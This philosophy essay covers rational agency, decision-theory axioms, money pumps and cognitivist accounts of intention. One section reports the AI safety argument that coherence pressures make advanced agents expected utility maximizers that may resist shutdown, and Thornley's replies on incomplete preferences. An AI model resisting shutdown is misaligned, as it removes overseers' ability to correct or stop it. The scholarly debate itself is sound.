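Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can see what the speaker does but doesn't know what she means, believes or wants, and these depend on one another. If the speaker puts up an umbrella, she may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. Davidson thought the interpreter has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and that her attitudes mostly fit together, because otherwise there would be no grounds for ascribing one set of attitudes rather than another. He called this assumption the principle of charity.

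In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. One of his constraints on the answer was that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis took such constraints from our ordinary theory of what people are like, so his view is close to functionalism, which defines belief and desire by what they cause.

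People can often predict a chess computer's move without knowing its program by supposing that it wants to win and will choose the best move it can find. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts what it will do.

All three philosophers require agents to be largely rational, not perfectly rational. That gives them a good answer to Korsgaard's complaint that if a person's conduct reveals her ends, she cannot fail to pursue them. The interpreter considers all of Mara's conduct, not just one morning's. An interpreter who held that she never intended to go would have to explain the alarm, and her dismay when she looks at the clock. It is simpler to suppose that she intended to go and didn't do what she knew going required. So interpretivism allows for irrationality, which an exceptionless means-end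 law did not.

### Is the constraint already a norm?

Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance contain the word "ought". We work out what beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and we predict that it will act on them. Lewis's phrase "good reasons" also appears normative. If no descriptive terms can replace these words, interpretivism uses norms to explain belief and desire, so it cannot also ground those norms in them.

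Beesley (2011), in *Making sense of reasons*, argues that descriptive replacements are available. He proposes that a practical reason is a set of attitudes from which an action follows, given the constraints that an agent must meet to be interpretable. Following Davidson, he takes these constraints from formal decision theory and formal semantics. Critics might object that meaning or preference is itself irreducibly normative, so the account would still rely on norms. Beesley answers that it is at least possible for a follower of Davidson to give non-normative accounts of both. He defends the view only as a plausible option for people who want to fit reasons into a scientific picture of the world, without claiming that it is true.

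Davidson's comparison with measuring length shows how the constraint could be descriptive. We can assign lengths to objects only because "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. This condition for measuring length contains no "ought". Perhaps we can likewise ascribe beliefs and desires only to things whose behaviour shows enough of the right pattern.

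The comparison also makes it hard to see how anyone could be at fault. If some objects didn't satisfy the condition on length, we would conclude that they had no lengths, not that they ought to change. Similarly, a creature whose behaviour made no sense at all would have no beliefs or desires, so it would not be irrational. Mara does have beliefs and desires, and her attitudes as a whole satisfy the constraint despite this morning's failure. A document counts as English if nearly all its words are English, but that doesn't make a French phrase in it a mistake. Likewise, the interpreter needs Mara to be rational only most of the time, and this requirement doesn't seem to make her failure a mistake.

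Beesley tries to explain the force of reasons by saying that agents have a constitutive commitment to function in accordance with the constraints. This may not help. If the commitment is only a strong tendency, Mara has merely departed from her tendency, which is not in itself a fault. If others can criticize her for failing to honour the commitment, it needs a descriptive explanation of its own.

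It is also unclear which norm the account would ground. Beesley compares Davidson's principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best all things considered, with a principle of maximization taken from decision theory. He argues that continence has psychological priority but that neither principle has rational priority, and that both are suitable for interpreting people. If so, the need to be interpretable doesn't settle which principle a person should follow when the two conflict. The account also seems to imply that Jo, who intends to murder someone and believes that this requires a cleaver, has a reason to use one. Beesley accepts that all reasons depend on what people want and tries to accommodate moral reasons by appealing to empathy.

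Interpreters may not even need to look for rationality. Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that they should look for attitudes like those they would have in the other person's place, including the mistakes they would make. This principle of humanity fits Mara well, since most of us have failed to get up for something we intended to do. But it requires only that she resemble her interpreter, and she would not be at fault merely for failing to do that.

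### The axioms

Decision theory makes the interpreter's task precise. The interpreter takes a person's preferences as evidence and assigns numbers to how much she values each outcome and, in some versions, to how likely she thinks it is. She compares lotteries, which give her various outcomes with various probabilities. We write X ≽ Y if she likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if she strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z gives her X with probability p and otherwise Z.

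The best-known theorem uses four axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states as follows.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons carry over from one pair to the next. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves her preference as it was. | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z |
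| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q between 0 and 1, pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that represents them, meaning that she likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility. We calculate expected utility as we do Sinhababu's expected desire satisfaction, with the utilities of outcomes in place of the strengths of desires. Her preferences determine the utilities once we have chosen a zero and a unit, as we do for a temperature scale.

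Suppose Mara prefers arriving at nine (A) to arriving at half past (B), and prefers that to missing the appointment (C). We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now suppose she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and otherwise C. Since the two options must have the same expected utility,

u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Given this number, Mara should prefer the gamble to B if the chance of A rises to 0.8. An even chance of B or C has an expected utility of 0.35, so she should be indifferent between that gamble and one that gives her a 0.35 chance of A and otherwise C. If she isn't, she violates one of the axioms, and no set of numbers will represent all her preferences.

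People's preferences often violate the axioms. In a problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second requires the opposite. These people clearly want money, and an interpreter could easily see that, so satisfying the axioms can't be necessary for having desires.

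### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given. Ramsey had already shown in "Truth and Probability" how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He needed a proposition that the person thinks as likely as not, and whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. Suppose Mara prefers tea to coffee, but is indifferent between a bet that gives her tea if a coin lands heads and coffee if tails, and a bet that gives her the reverse. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely. By offering bets on such propositions, Ramsey could compare the differences in value between outcomes and so measure utilities.

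He could then measure other degrees of belief. Suppose Mara will arrive at nine if a certain bridge is open and miss her appointment if it is closed, and she is indifferent between taking that route and arriving at half past for certain. Her degree of belief that the bridge is open is

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) = (0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7.

Leonard Savage proved a full theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. If Mara would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, she thinks rain is more likely. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a probability function and a utility function. This seems close to what Davidson's interpreter wanted, which was to work out beliefs and desires from choices.

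### Other interpretations of the same preferences

According to the theorems, if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, then there are numbers that represent them. It doesn't follow that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that they should, so it would be circular to use the theorems to explain why preferences ought to be coherent.

It is also doubtful that the numbers describe anything in the person's mind. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the same preferences can be represented in other ways. In his example, he multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1 to get a degree of belief on a scale from 1 to 10. For the gamble that gives Mara a 0.7 chance of arriving at nine, her degree of belief that she will be on time is then 7.3, and her degree of belief that she will miss the appointment is 3.7. These add up to 11, but a certainty gets only 10, so they don't behave like probabilities.

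Zynda combines these degrees of belief with a different rule of choice. The rule multiplies each outcome's utility by the degree of belief in that outcome, adds the results, and subtracts the sum of the outcomes' utilities. The gamble gets 7.3 × 1 + 3.7 × 0 − 1 = 6.3, and arriving at half past for certain gets 10 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 6.3, so Mara is indifferent, as before. The new rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so it ranks every option the same way. Mara can therefore be interpreted either as having probabilistic beliefs and maximizing expected utility, or as having beliefs that are not probabilities and maximizing something else.

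If this is only a change of notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, then it is also a matter of notation that Mara's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. In that case, a norm requiring them to do so could not come from her choices.

Other examples keep the usual rule and change the beliefs we attribute to the person. Suppose Mara thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and values prizes the same in both. We could say instead that she thinks rain twice as likely as dry weather (2/3 against 1/3) but cares half as much about what she gets when it rains. A prize of utility u then contributes 2/3 × u/2 = u/3 in rain and 1/3 × u = u/3 in dry weather, instead of u/2 in each. Every total shrinks by the same proportion, so her preferences are unchanged. Savage's method excludes this interpretation by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the weather, but her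 choices among these acts don't show that the assumption is true of her.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg concluded in 2011 that representation theorems cannot be used to define degrees of belief and utilities, or to justify the norms of having probabilistic beliefs and maximizing expected utility. An interpretivist could try to choose between the interpretations by using more evidence, such as what Mara says and how surprised she is when it rains. That may well identify her beliefs, but the norm would then depend on a richer account of belief rather than on the theorem.

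John Broome raised a related problem about how to describe the options. His character Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. These preferences seem circular, but they are not if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, since Maurice is then comparing four outcomes rather than three.

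If we could always divide outcomes like this, no preferences would ever violate transitivity and the axiom would require nothing. So we have to say when a difference between outcomes is large enough to count. Broome says a difference counts if it makes it rational to have a preference between the outcomes. That restores the norm, but it relies on a prior judgement about which preferences are rational. A purely descriptive account would need some other way to draw the line, such as what the person in fact cares about. That may not be enough, since a person could care about any difference.

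### Sugden's Hume

Many economists treat the axioms as a more exact statement of Hume's view that reason serves the passions. The economist Robert Sugden disagrees. In "Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory" (2006), he reads Hume as offering a descriptive psychology of choice that needs no theory of rational action to complete it. On this reading, desires are feelings that arise when people associate an idea with pleasure or pain, rather than attitudes to propositions, each with a fixed place in one ranking.

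This psychology does not guarantee that preferences will be transitive. Mara may think mostly of comfort when she compares the train with the bus, of the fare when she compares the bus with a taxi, and of the crowd on the platform when she compares a taxi with the train. Each comparison produces a real feeling, and together these feelings can lead her to prefer the train to the bus, the bus to the taxi, and the taxi to the train.

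Sugden and Graham Loomes had earlier developed a theory of choice based on regret, in which a person's choices can go in a circle even when they make every comparison in the same way. Three bets on the roll of a die can illustrate this.

| Bet | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Y | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| Z | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Suppose X, Y and Z are bets on the roll of a die, and each gives an equal chance of £10, £20 or £30. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require a woman choosing between them to be indifferent. But suppose she minds missing out on £20 more than twice as much as she minds missing out on £10. If she chooses X over Y, she will miss out on £10 if the die shows 1 to 4. If she chooses Y over X, she will miss out on £20 if it shows 5 or 6. She therefore prefers X to Y. By the same reasoning, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

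This woman's preferences are not coherent, but her desires have ordinary causes and effects, and an interpreter can predict what she will do and understand why she does it. This is a problem for anyone who expects the consistency axioms to follow from what desires are.

### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms often argue that incoherent preferences are costly. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so will waste a lot of money on taxis between them.

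The same thing can happen to Mara if she starts with a train ticket and prefers the train to the bus, the bus to a taxi and a taxi to the train, each strongly enough to pay £1 to swap.

1. A trader offers her a taxi voucher for the train ticket and £1, and she accepts.
2. He offers her a bus ticket for the voucher and £1, and she accepts.
3. He offers her the train ticket back for the bus ticket and £1, and she accepts.

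Mara now has the ticket she started with and £3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

An obvious reply is that Mara should have foreseen the whole series of trades. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in the standard version treats each choice as her last. If she considered the whole series, she could keep the ticket she had.

Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this in 2020 with a pump that works on people who do look ahead. Mara can buy the train ticket now for £1 or wait. If she waits, she can have a bus ticket free or wait again. If she waits again, she can have either a taxi voucher or the train ticket, both free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the end she would choose the taxi, because she prefers it to the train. The middle choice is therefore between the bus and the taxi, and she would choose the bus. Her choice now is between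 the bus and the train for £1, so she pays for the train, even though she could have had the same ticket free by waiting twice.

Mara could avoid the loss by planning to wait for the free train ticket and keeping to her plan even though she will prefer the taxi at the end. Philosophers call this resolute choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) devotes a chapter to arguing against it. He uses money pumps to defend all the axioms of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality. He claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a weaker result for continuity.

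Even a successful money pump relies on an assumption about what Mara wants, since a loss of £3 counts against her preferences only if she would rather keep the money. The loss also depends on her meeting the trader. If she never did, her preferences would be just as circular but would cost her nothing. The loss is therefore better understood as a sign that her preferences conflict than as what is wrong with them, and counting that conflict as a fault still requires a norm.

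### Whether avoiding losses requires complete preferences

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to argue that advanced artificial agents will behave like expected utility maximizers, and may therefore resist attempts to shut them down. They claim that theorems show agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless their behaviour can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and that advanced agents won't choose such strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

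Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of Von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

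Completeness matters most to Thornley's argument, because expected utility maximization cannot represent incomplete preferences, and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. Thornley argues that an agent who always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences, because lacking a preference can be a preferential gap rather than indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. In that case she has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

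Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps, which Gustafsson also discusses. Our collector has the egg and a dollar. She may swap them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and may then swap the album for the egg alone, leaving her a dollar worse off. But her preferences don't require either trade, and Thornley proposes a policy that protects her, which is never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, this policy stops her from trading the album for the egg alone.

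The policy never requires her to choose against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming and she can predict her own choices. Suppose she turned down A, and the policy now forbids X because X is worse than A. If the only other option, Y, were worse than X, it would also be worse than A. Giving up A could then only have led to something worse, and she would have foreseen this and kept A.

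One commenter replied to Thornley with a small theorem showing that if an agent assigns a price to every possible move between states of the world, and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, and the commenter acknowledged that it assumes completeness by giving every move a price. They agreed about the mathematics, but the commenter found Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd and thought his criticism was less new than he claimed.

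Wentworth and Lorell (2023) make a more substantial objection in *Why Not Subagents?*, that agents with incomplete preferences can gain by completing them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if neither objects. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no shared preference between anchovy and either of the others.

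Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Either way, one of them objects, so they keep mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. On average, John gets 1.5 and David gets 2. If they instead agree in advance to accept both trades, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so John averages 2 and David 2.5. If the offers are not equally likely, they can randomize the agreement so that they have anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with such preferences would also want to commit itself to more complete ones.

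Thornley replied that the loss comes from judging each trade separately. He suggested that agents instead avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every ranking the agent has and better by at least one. Under this rule, an agent that knows it can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will not stop at mushroom. Wentworth answered that agents often don't know what offers are coming. Thornley then treated the unknown offer as a gamble. If there is an even chance that the agent will be offered pepperoni later, and it would accept with probability p, then accepting anchovy now gives it a 0.5p chance of ending up with pepperoni and otherwise leaves it with anchovy. If the agent has no preference between that gamble and mushroom, it may choose either without choosing a dominated strategy.

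He did concede that the designer of a short-sighted agent might have reason to give it complete preferences, though this depends on the circumstances. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. In half of all cases, choosing A means missing an improved version of A, and in the other half, choosing B means missing an improved version of B. The agent's chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1−p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so completing its preferences would not help. Where completing them does help, the pressure to do so comes from the designer and not from the agent's own preferences.

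*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives formal results that support Thornley. Under its rule, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not previously worse than another such plan. Agents that plan ahead by this rule avoid foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty, without completing their preferences. When agents don't know what choices they will face, repeated choice may fill some gaps in their preferences, but it fills none if no new options appear.

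In the discussion of these results, Wentworth objected that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The author replied that choosing B over an improved version of A doesn't show a preference for B, because the agent might choose the improved A next time. Under uncertainty, we can infer even less from a choice, because it depends on both beliefs and preferences and so gives us only "one equation in two unknowns". Economists often fill in the missing information by assuming, for example, that people's beliefs match the objective chances.

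Davidson's interpreter has the same difficulty with the collector. If the collector keeps the album today, she may prefer it to the egg, be indifferent between them, or have a gap in her preferences, and only her choices in other situations could show which. An interpreter who assumes her preferences are complete will look for a single utility function, but one who drops that assumption can represent them by a set of expected utilities, as Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows for a standard set of axioms. If the collector's further choices fit the whole set but no single member of it, she has no single utility function for a norm of maximization to apply to, though she still wants both the album and the egg.

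## Practical norms derived from norms on belief

Norms on belief can seem less mysterious than norms on action. If Mara believes both that the 8:10 train is running and that it isn't, we can easily say what has gone wrong, because one of her beliefs must be false. Some philosophers have therefore tried to show that practical norms are really norms on belief. If they are right, we only need to explain norms on belief.

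### Faulty beliefs behind desires

The simplest proposal is Hume's, and Smith shows how a defender could make it systematic. We start with a norm of truth, that we should believe p if p is true and believe not-p if p is false. We then try to trace every criticism of a desire to a violation of this norm. The man who wants to drink the petrol believes something false. Another man wants to buy a Picasso but doesn't know that the painting in front of him is one. We might say that he should want to buy it, but mean only that he has missed a truth and would want the painting if he knew.

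Mara hasn't missed any truth about the trains, so the proposal doesn't cover her case. Smith points out that the proposal is incomplete even where it seems to work. Learning the truth would make the second man want the painting only if he combined his new belief with his desire for a Picasso, and a norm about believing truths doesn't require him to do that.

Smith therefore accepts a separate norm on forming desires, though he says it needs careful wording. A man may want money and believe that he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, but he is not irrational if he has no desire to kill her.

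Smith argues for a separate norm on the assumption that nothing is wrong with the person's beliefs. That is plausible for someone who merely desires something, since people often want what they don't expect to get. But Mara intends to be at her appointment, and perhaps nobody can intend something without a belief about whether it will happen. If so, something may be wrong with her beliefs.

### Intentions as beliefs

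Cognitivism about practical reason is the view that norms on intention come from norms on the beliefs that intentions are or involve. Gilbert Harman defended an early version in 1976. He held that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and that the aim of all reasoning is to make a person's beliefs more coherent. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya went further and argued that an intention is itself a kind of belief. This belief is practical in that it is about what one will do, and its content includes no "ought".

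Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that an intention is simply a belief that one will do something, reached through practical reasoning. For example, a student's belief that she will fail an exam is a prediction if she holds it because she hasn't studied, but an intention if she holds it because she sees some point in failing, such as impressing someone.

Marušić and Schwenkler use a distinction of Velleman's to explain how this second attitude can be a belief, even though beliefs aim at truth and a wish to impress someone is not evidence. A person can accept something so as to reflect the truth or so as to create it, and she is committed to its truth either way. When it is up to the student whether she fails, there is no independent fact for her to discover.

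A non-normative version of this theory would have to explain what it is for an action to appear worthwhile. The student's belief contains no normative term, but what makes it an intention is that she holds it because failing appears worthwhile to her. How something appears to a person is a psychological fact, so a descriptive account may be possible, perhaps in terms of what she desires.

### Deriving means-end coherence

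If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, a cognitivist can derive means-end coherence from norms on belief. The following derivation adapts one from Brunero, who attributes it, with small differences, to Setiya.

1. Mara intends to be at her appointment at nine.
2. So she believes that she will be there at nine.
3. She also believes that she will be there only if she intends to take the 8:10 train.
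4. Closure: rationality requires that if a person believes P, and believes that if P then Q, then she believes Q.
5. So rationality requires Mara to believe that she intends to take the train, unless she gives up the belief in step 2 or the belief in step 3.
6. If she gives up the belief in step 2, she no longer intends to be at her appointment. If she gives up the belief in step 3, she no longer thinks that she has to intend to take the train.
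7. If she keeps both beliefs and comes to believe that she intends to take the train, rationality requires this belief about her own intentions to be true.
8. So rationality requires Mara to intend to take the train, unless she gives up her end or her belief about the means.

The conclusion is the wide-scope norm, so it doesn't imply that Jo, who intends a murder, has any reason to use a cleaver. The norm also applies to people who disapprove of their own ends. Wallace describes someone who decides, against her better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and tracks down the one shop that sells it. If she knew that she had to go to that shop to get the rum but didn't intend to go, she would be incoherent, even though she thinks it would be better not to buy it.

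The requirement that intentions be consistent follows even more directly. If Mara intends to be at her appointment at nine and at home at nine to let the plumber in, by the same assumption she believes she will be in both places. She also believes she can't be, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

### Intending without expecting to succeed

Step 2 is the most disputed, because people seem able to intend to do something without believing that they will do it. A man could intend to lift a heavy log that has fallen onto his porch but have no view about whether he will manage. Michael Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home. The cyclist knows that he tends to ride home without thinking, so he doesn't believe that he will stop, but he doesn't believe that he won't either. Similarly, if Mara has slept through many alarms, she may sincerely intend to be at her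 appointment and have no settled opinion about whether she will get there. The derivation would then not apply to her, though she would be just as incoherent if she didn't intend to take the train.

Harman suggested that in such cases people intend only to try. This may save the claim that people expect to do what they intend, but Brunero argues that it ruins the derivation. Suppose the man believes that he will lift the log only if he intends to bend his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them. He is plainly incoherent. But he may know that he can try to lift a log without bending his knees, because he did so last time and failed. If he intends only to try, then bending his knees is not a necessary means to his end, and the cognitivist has to say that his attitudes are coherent.

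The reply also fits the cyclist badly. As Holton remarked, the shop isn't under siege, so the cyclist has nothing to try to get past. Levy adds, in *Why Cognitivism?*, that if the cyclist may forget to stop, he may equally forget to try to stop, so he needn't believe that he will try.

Velleman replies that "intend" has two senses. A person may have settled that something will happen, which involves believing that she will succeed, or she may only have made it her goal, which does not. But Brunero points out that the requirement of means-end coherence applies to both. The man with the log has only a goal, yet he is still incoherent if he doesn't intend to bend his knees.

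The cognitivist therefore faces a dilemma. If "intention" covers everything that means-end coherence applies to, people sometimes intend to do things without believing they will do them. If it covers only cases in which they do believe this, the derivation leaves out people to whom the norm applies.

### The case for a link between intention and belief

The claim that people always believe they will do what they intend would still be worth defending if there were strong independent arguments for it. One argument is that people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which is also how they express a belief about the future. Paul Grice imagined someone who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. His listener is baffled, and tells him he should have said he intended to go if he could.

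Levy examines this argument and others for cognitivism and finds none compelling. Saying "I am going to" do something may express an intention directly, much as a groan expresses pain, without asserting that anything will happen. Even if it is an assertion, it may only suggest that the speaker expects to succeed. A speaker can cancel such a suggestion without sounding contradictory, as in "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it."

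Velleman's other arguments are about planning. He asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he has no view about whether he will be there, and why he should have to buy a ticket that may go to waste. Brunero answers that people often plan around intentions that may fail. When a basketball player shoots, a teammate moves into position for the rebound, which would be pointless if the teammate assumed that the shot would go in. The wide-scope norm doesn't require Velleman to buy the ticket, because he can give up the trip instead, which may be sensible if he doubts that he will go.

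Cognitivists also point out that people seem to know what they are doing without observing themselves. Elizabeth Anscombe noted that someone opening a window doesn't have to watch her own movements to know that she is opening it. If intending is believing, and such beliefs can amount to knowledge, this kind of self-knowledge is less puzzling. Levy objects that the same explanation would give people knowledge of what they are going to do later, which is much less plausible. On Monday night, Mara's intention to be at her Tuesday appointment isn't enough for her to know that she will be there.

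Levy thinks we should withhold judgement on cognitivism until someone offers better arguments, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it is false. That seems a fair verdict on step 2. But the man and his log are still a problem for the derivation, because any way of denying that he intends to lift the log also implies that the norm doesn't apply to him.

### Weaker beliefs

Wallace's version of cognitivism doesn't need the belief that one will succeed. He assumes only that a person who intends something believes that it is possible for her to do it. Someone can want global warming to stop at once while knowing that it can't, but we wouldn't say that she intends to stop it at once. If Mara is aware that she hasn't decided to take the train, her beliefs will include these three:

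1. It is possible for me to be at my appointment.
2. It is possible for me to be at my appointment only if I intend to take the train.
3. I do not intend to take the train.

These can't all be true, so Mara's beliefs are inconsistent unless she changes one of her attitudes. Wallace doesn't mean that the laws of physics or logic rule out every way of getting there except the train. A helicopter might land outside and fly her there, but she has no reason to expect this, so she leaves it out of her deliberation.

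Brunero objects to the second belief in the list. While Mara lies in bed undecided, it is still possible for her to be at her appointment, because it is still possible for her to decide to take the train. What is impossible is for her to be there without deciding. Let A stand for "I am at my appointment", T for "I intend to take the train", and ◇ for "it is possible that". Wallace's argument needs the first of these sets of beliefs, but Mara seems to have the second:

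| Wallace's version | Brunero's correction |
|---|---|
| ◇A | ◇A |
| ◇A → T | not ◇(A and not T) |
| not T | not T |

The beliefs on the left are inconsistent, but those on the right are consistent, since they allow that she could still intend to take the train and be at her appointment, even though she doesn't intend to now.

One could instead take "possible" to mean "not excluded by anything else I believe". Mara's beliefs do exclude her being there, if she knows that she hasn't decided and thinks that she had to. But if she notices this, she will stop thinking it possible for her to be there, and then, by Wallace's assumption, she no longer intends to be there. On this reading, nobody could be aware of being means-end incoherent, because becoming aware of it would end the intention. This is a serious problem, since John Broome's man on the windowsill seems to know exactly what he is failing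 to do.

Brunero's proposed repair assumes only that a person who intends to do something doesn't believe she certainly won't do it. Mara believes that she doesn't intend to take the train, and that if she doesn't intend to take it, she certainly won't be at her appointment. Closure then requires her either to believe she certainly won't be there or to revise one of these beliefs. If she forms that belief, she no longer intends to go. So as long as she is incoherent and knows that she doesn't intend to take the train, her beliefs violate closure.

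Even this assumption has critics. Anscombe described a man hanging from a ledge who intends to hold on though he is as certain as he can be that he will fall, and a prisoner who is determined not to break under torture though he is equally certain that he will. Holton finds such cases convincing. Brunero replies that these people may intend only to hold out for as long as they can, which they don't believe is impossible. This seems right about the man on the ledge, but less clearly right about the prisoner, who may well aim never to talk.

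### False beliefs about one's own intentions

All these derivations depend on Mara knowing what she intends. Suppose she wrongly believes that she has decided to take the train. She believes that she will be at her appointment, that this requires her to intend to take the train, and that she does intend to take it. These beliefs satisfy closure, but she is still means-end incoherent because she does not intend to take the train, and step 7 was meant to rule this out.

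Wallace defends that step by arguing that people can normally tell what they intend. Someone who sincerely believes over a period of time that she intends to take the train will start to plan around taking it, which is much of what intending amounts to. If she believes it without intending it, a moment's reflection should correct her, so it is irrational for her to go on believing it. He allows that some intentions could be unconscious, but he doubts that the norm applies to them. A man with an unconscious intention to avenge a childhood slight doesn't seem irrational if he never takes the means to revenge.

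But a false belief about oneself is not always a failure of coherence. Mara may simply have misremembered, and her other attitudes may give her no clue to the mistake. Brunero thinks the cognitivist does best to accept that she is not irrational in this case. We don't call someone irrational for missing a means she doesn't know about, or for not yet intending something she trusts herself to intend later. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the norm, because Mara is means-end incoherent by the original definition whatever she thinks about her own mind.

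Even if intentions are beliefs, the difficulty remains, because Mara would have the intention only if she had the right kind of belief. On Marušić and Schwenkler's view, she could believe that she will take the train without intending to, if she predicts it on the grounds that a friend always drags her out of bed in time. Closure requires her to believe certain things, but it doesn't require her to believe them as decisions rather than as predictions.

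Broome proposes a way to use logic without relying on what people believe about their own intentions. He suggests that to intend something is to be set on making a proposition true. If Mara is set on making it true that she attends her appointment, and believes that this can be true only if she takes the train, then she will defeat her own aim unless she is set on making it true that she takes the train. Wallace objects that this account covers side effects as well as means. He can get to his eleven o'clock class only if he drives there, and he can drive there only if he crushes the acorns on the road, but he needn't intend to crush them. Broome answers that people intend only what they regard as means, even if they are also set on making the side effects true. If so, being set on making something true differs from intending it, and the difference still needs explaining.

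### Consistency of intentions

The weaker assumptions avoid most of the trouble over step 2, but they can't explain why Mara shouldn't intend both to be at her appointment and to be at home with the plumber. Bratman pointed this out against Wallace. She could be at her appointment at nine, and she could be at home at nine, even though she can't be in both places. Brunero's own assumption has the same problem, since she needn't be certain that she will miss the appointment or certain that she won't be at home.

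A belief of intermediate strength doesn't help either. Robert Audi proposed that intending to do something involves believing that one is more likely than not to do it. This handles Mara's case, because she can't consistently believe both that she will probably be at her appointment and that she will probably be at home. But Brunero describes a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and each day picks four of them at random to bring to market. Each kind has a four in five chance of being there, so a shopper could believe of each that she will probably buy it. These beliefs are consistent, but if she separately intends to buy each of the five kinds while knowing that the farmer will bring only four, her intentions are irrational.

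Only the strong assumption, that people believe they will do whatever they intend, explains why these intentions conflict, and this is the assumption that the examples of the cyclist and the man with the log put in doubt. A cognitivist could accept a separate practical norm of consistency and still explain means-end coherence by belief. But Brunero notes that whatever explained the separate norm might also explain means-end coherence, which would make the appeal to belief unnecessary.

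Other practical norms seem harder to derive from norms on belief. Cognitivists have not explained what is wrong with Mara if she believes that she ought to cancel her appointment but doesn't intend to. The approach also doesn't obviously apply to circular preferences, since someone can have them without having inconsistent beliefs about what she will do.

### Which attitude to change

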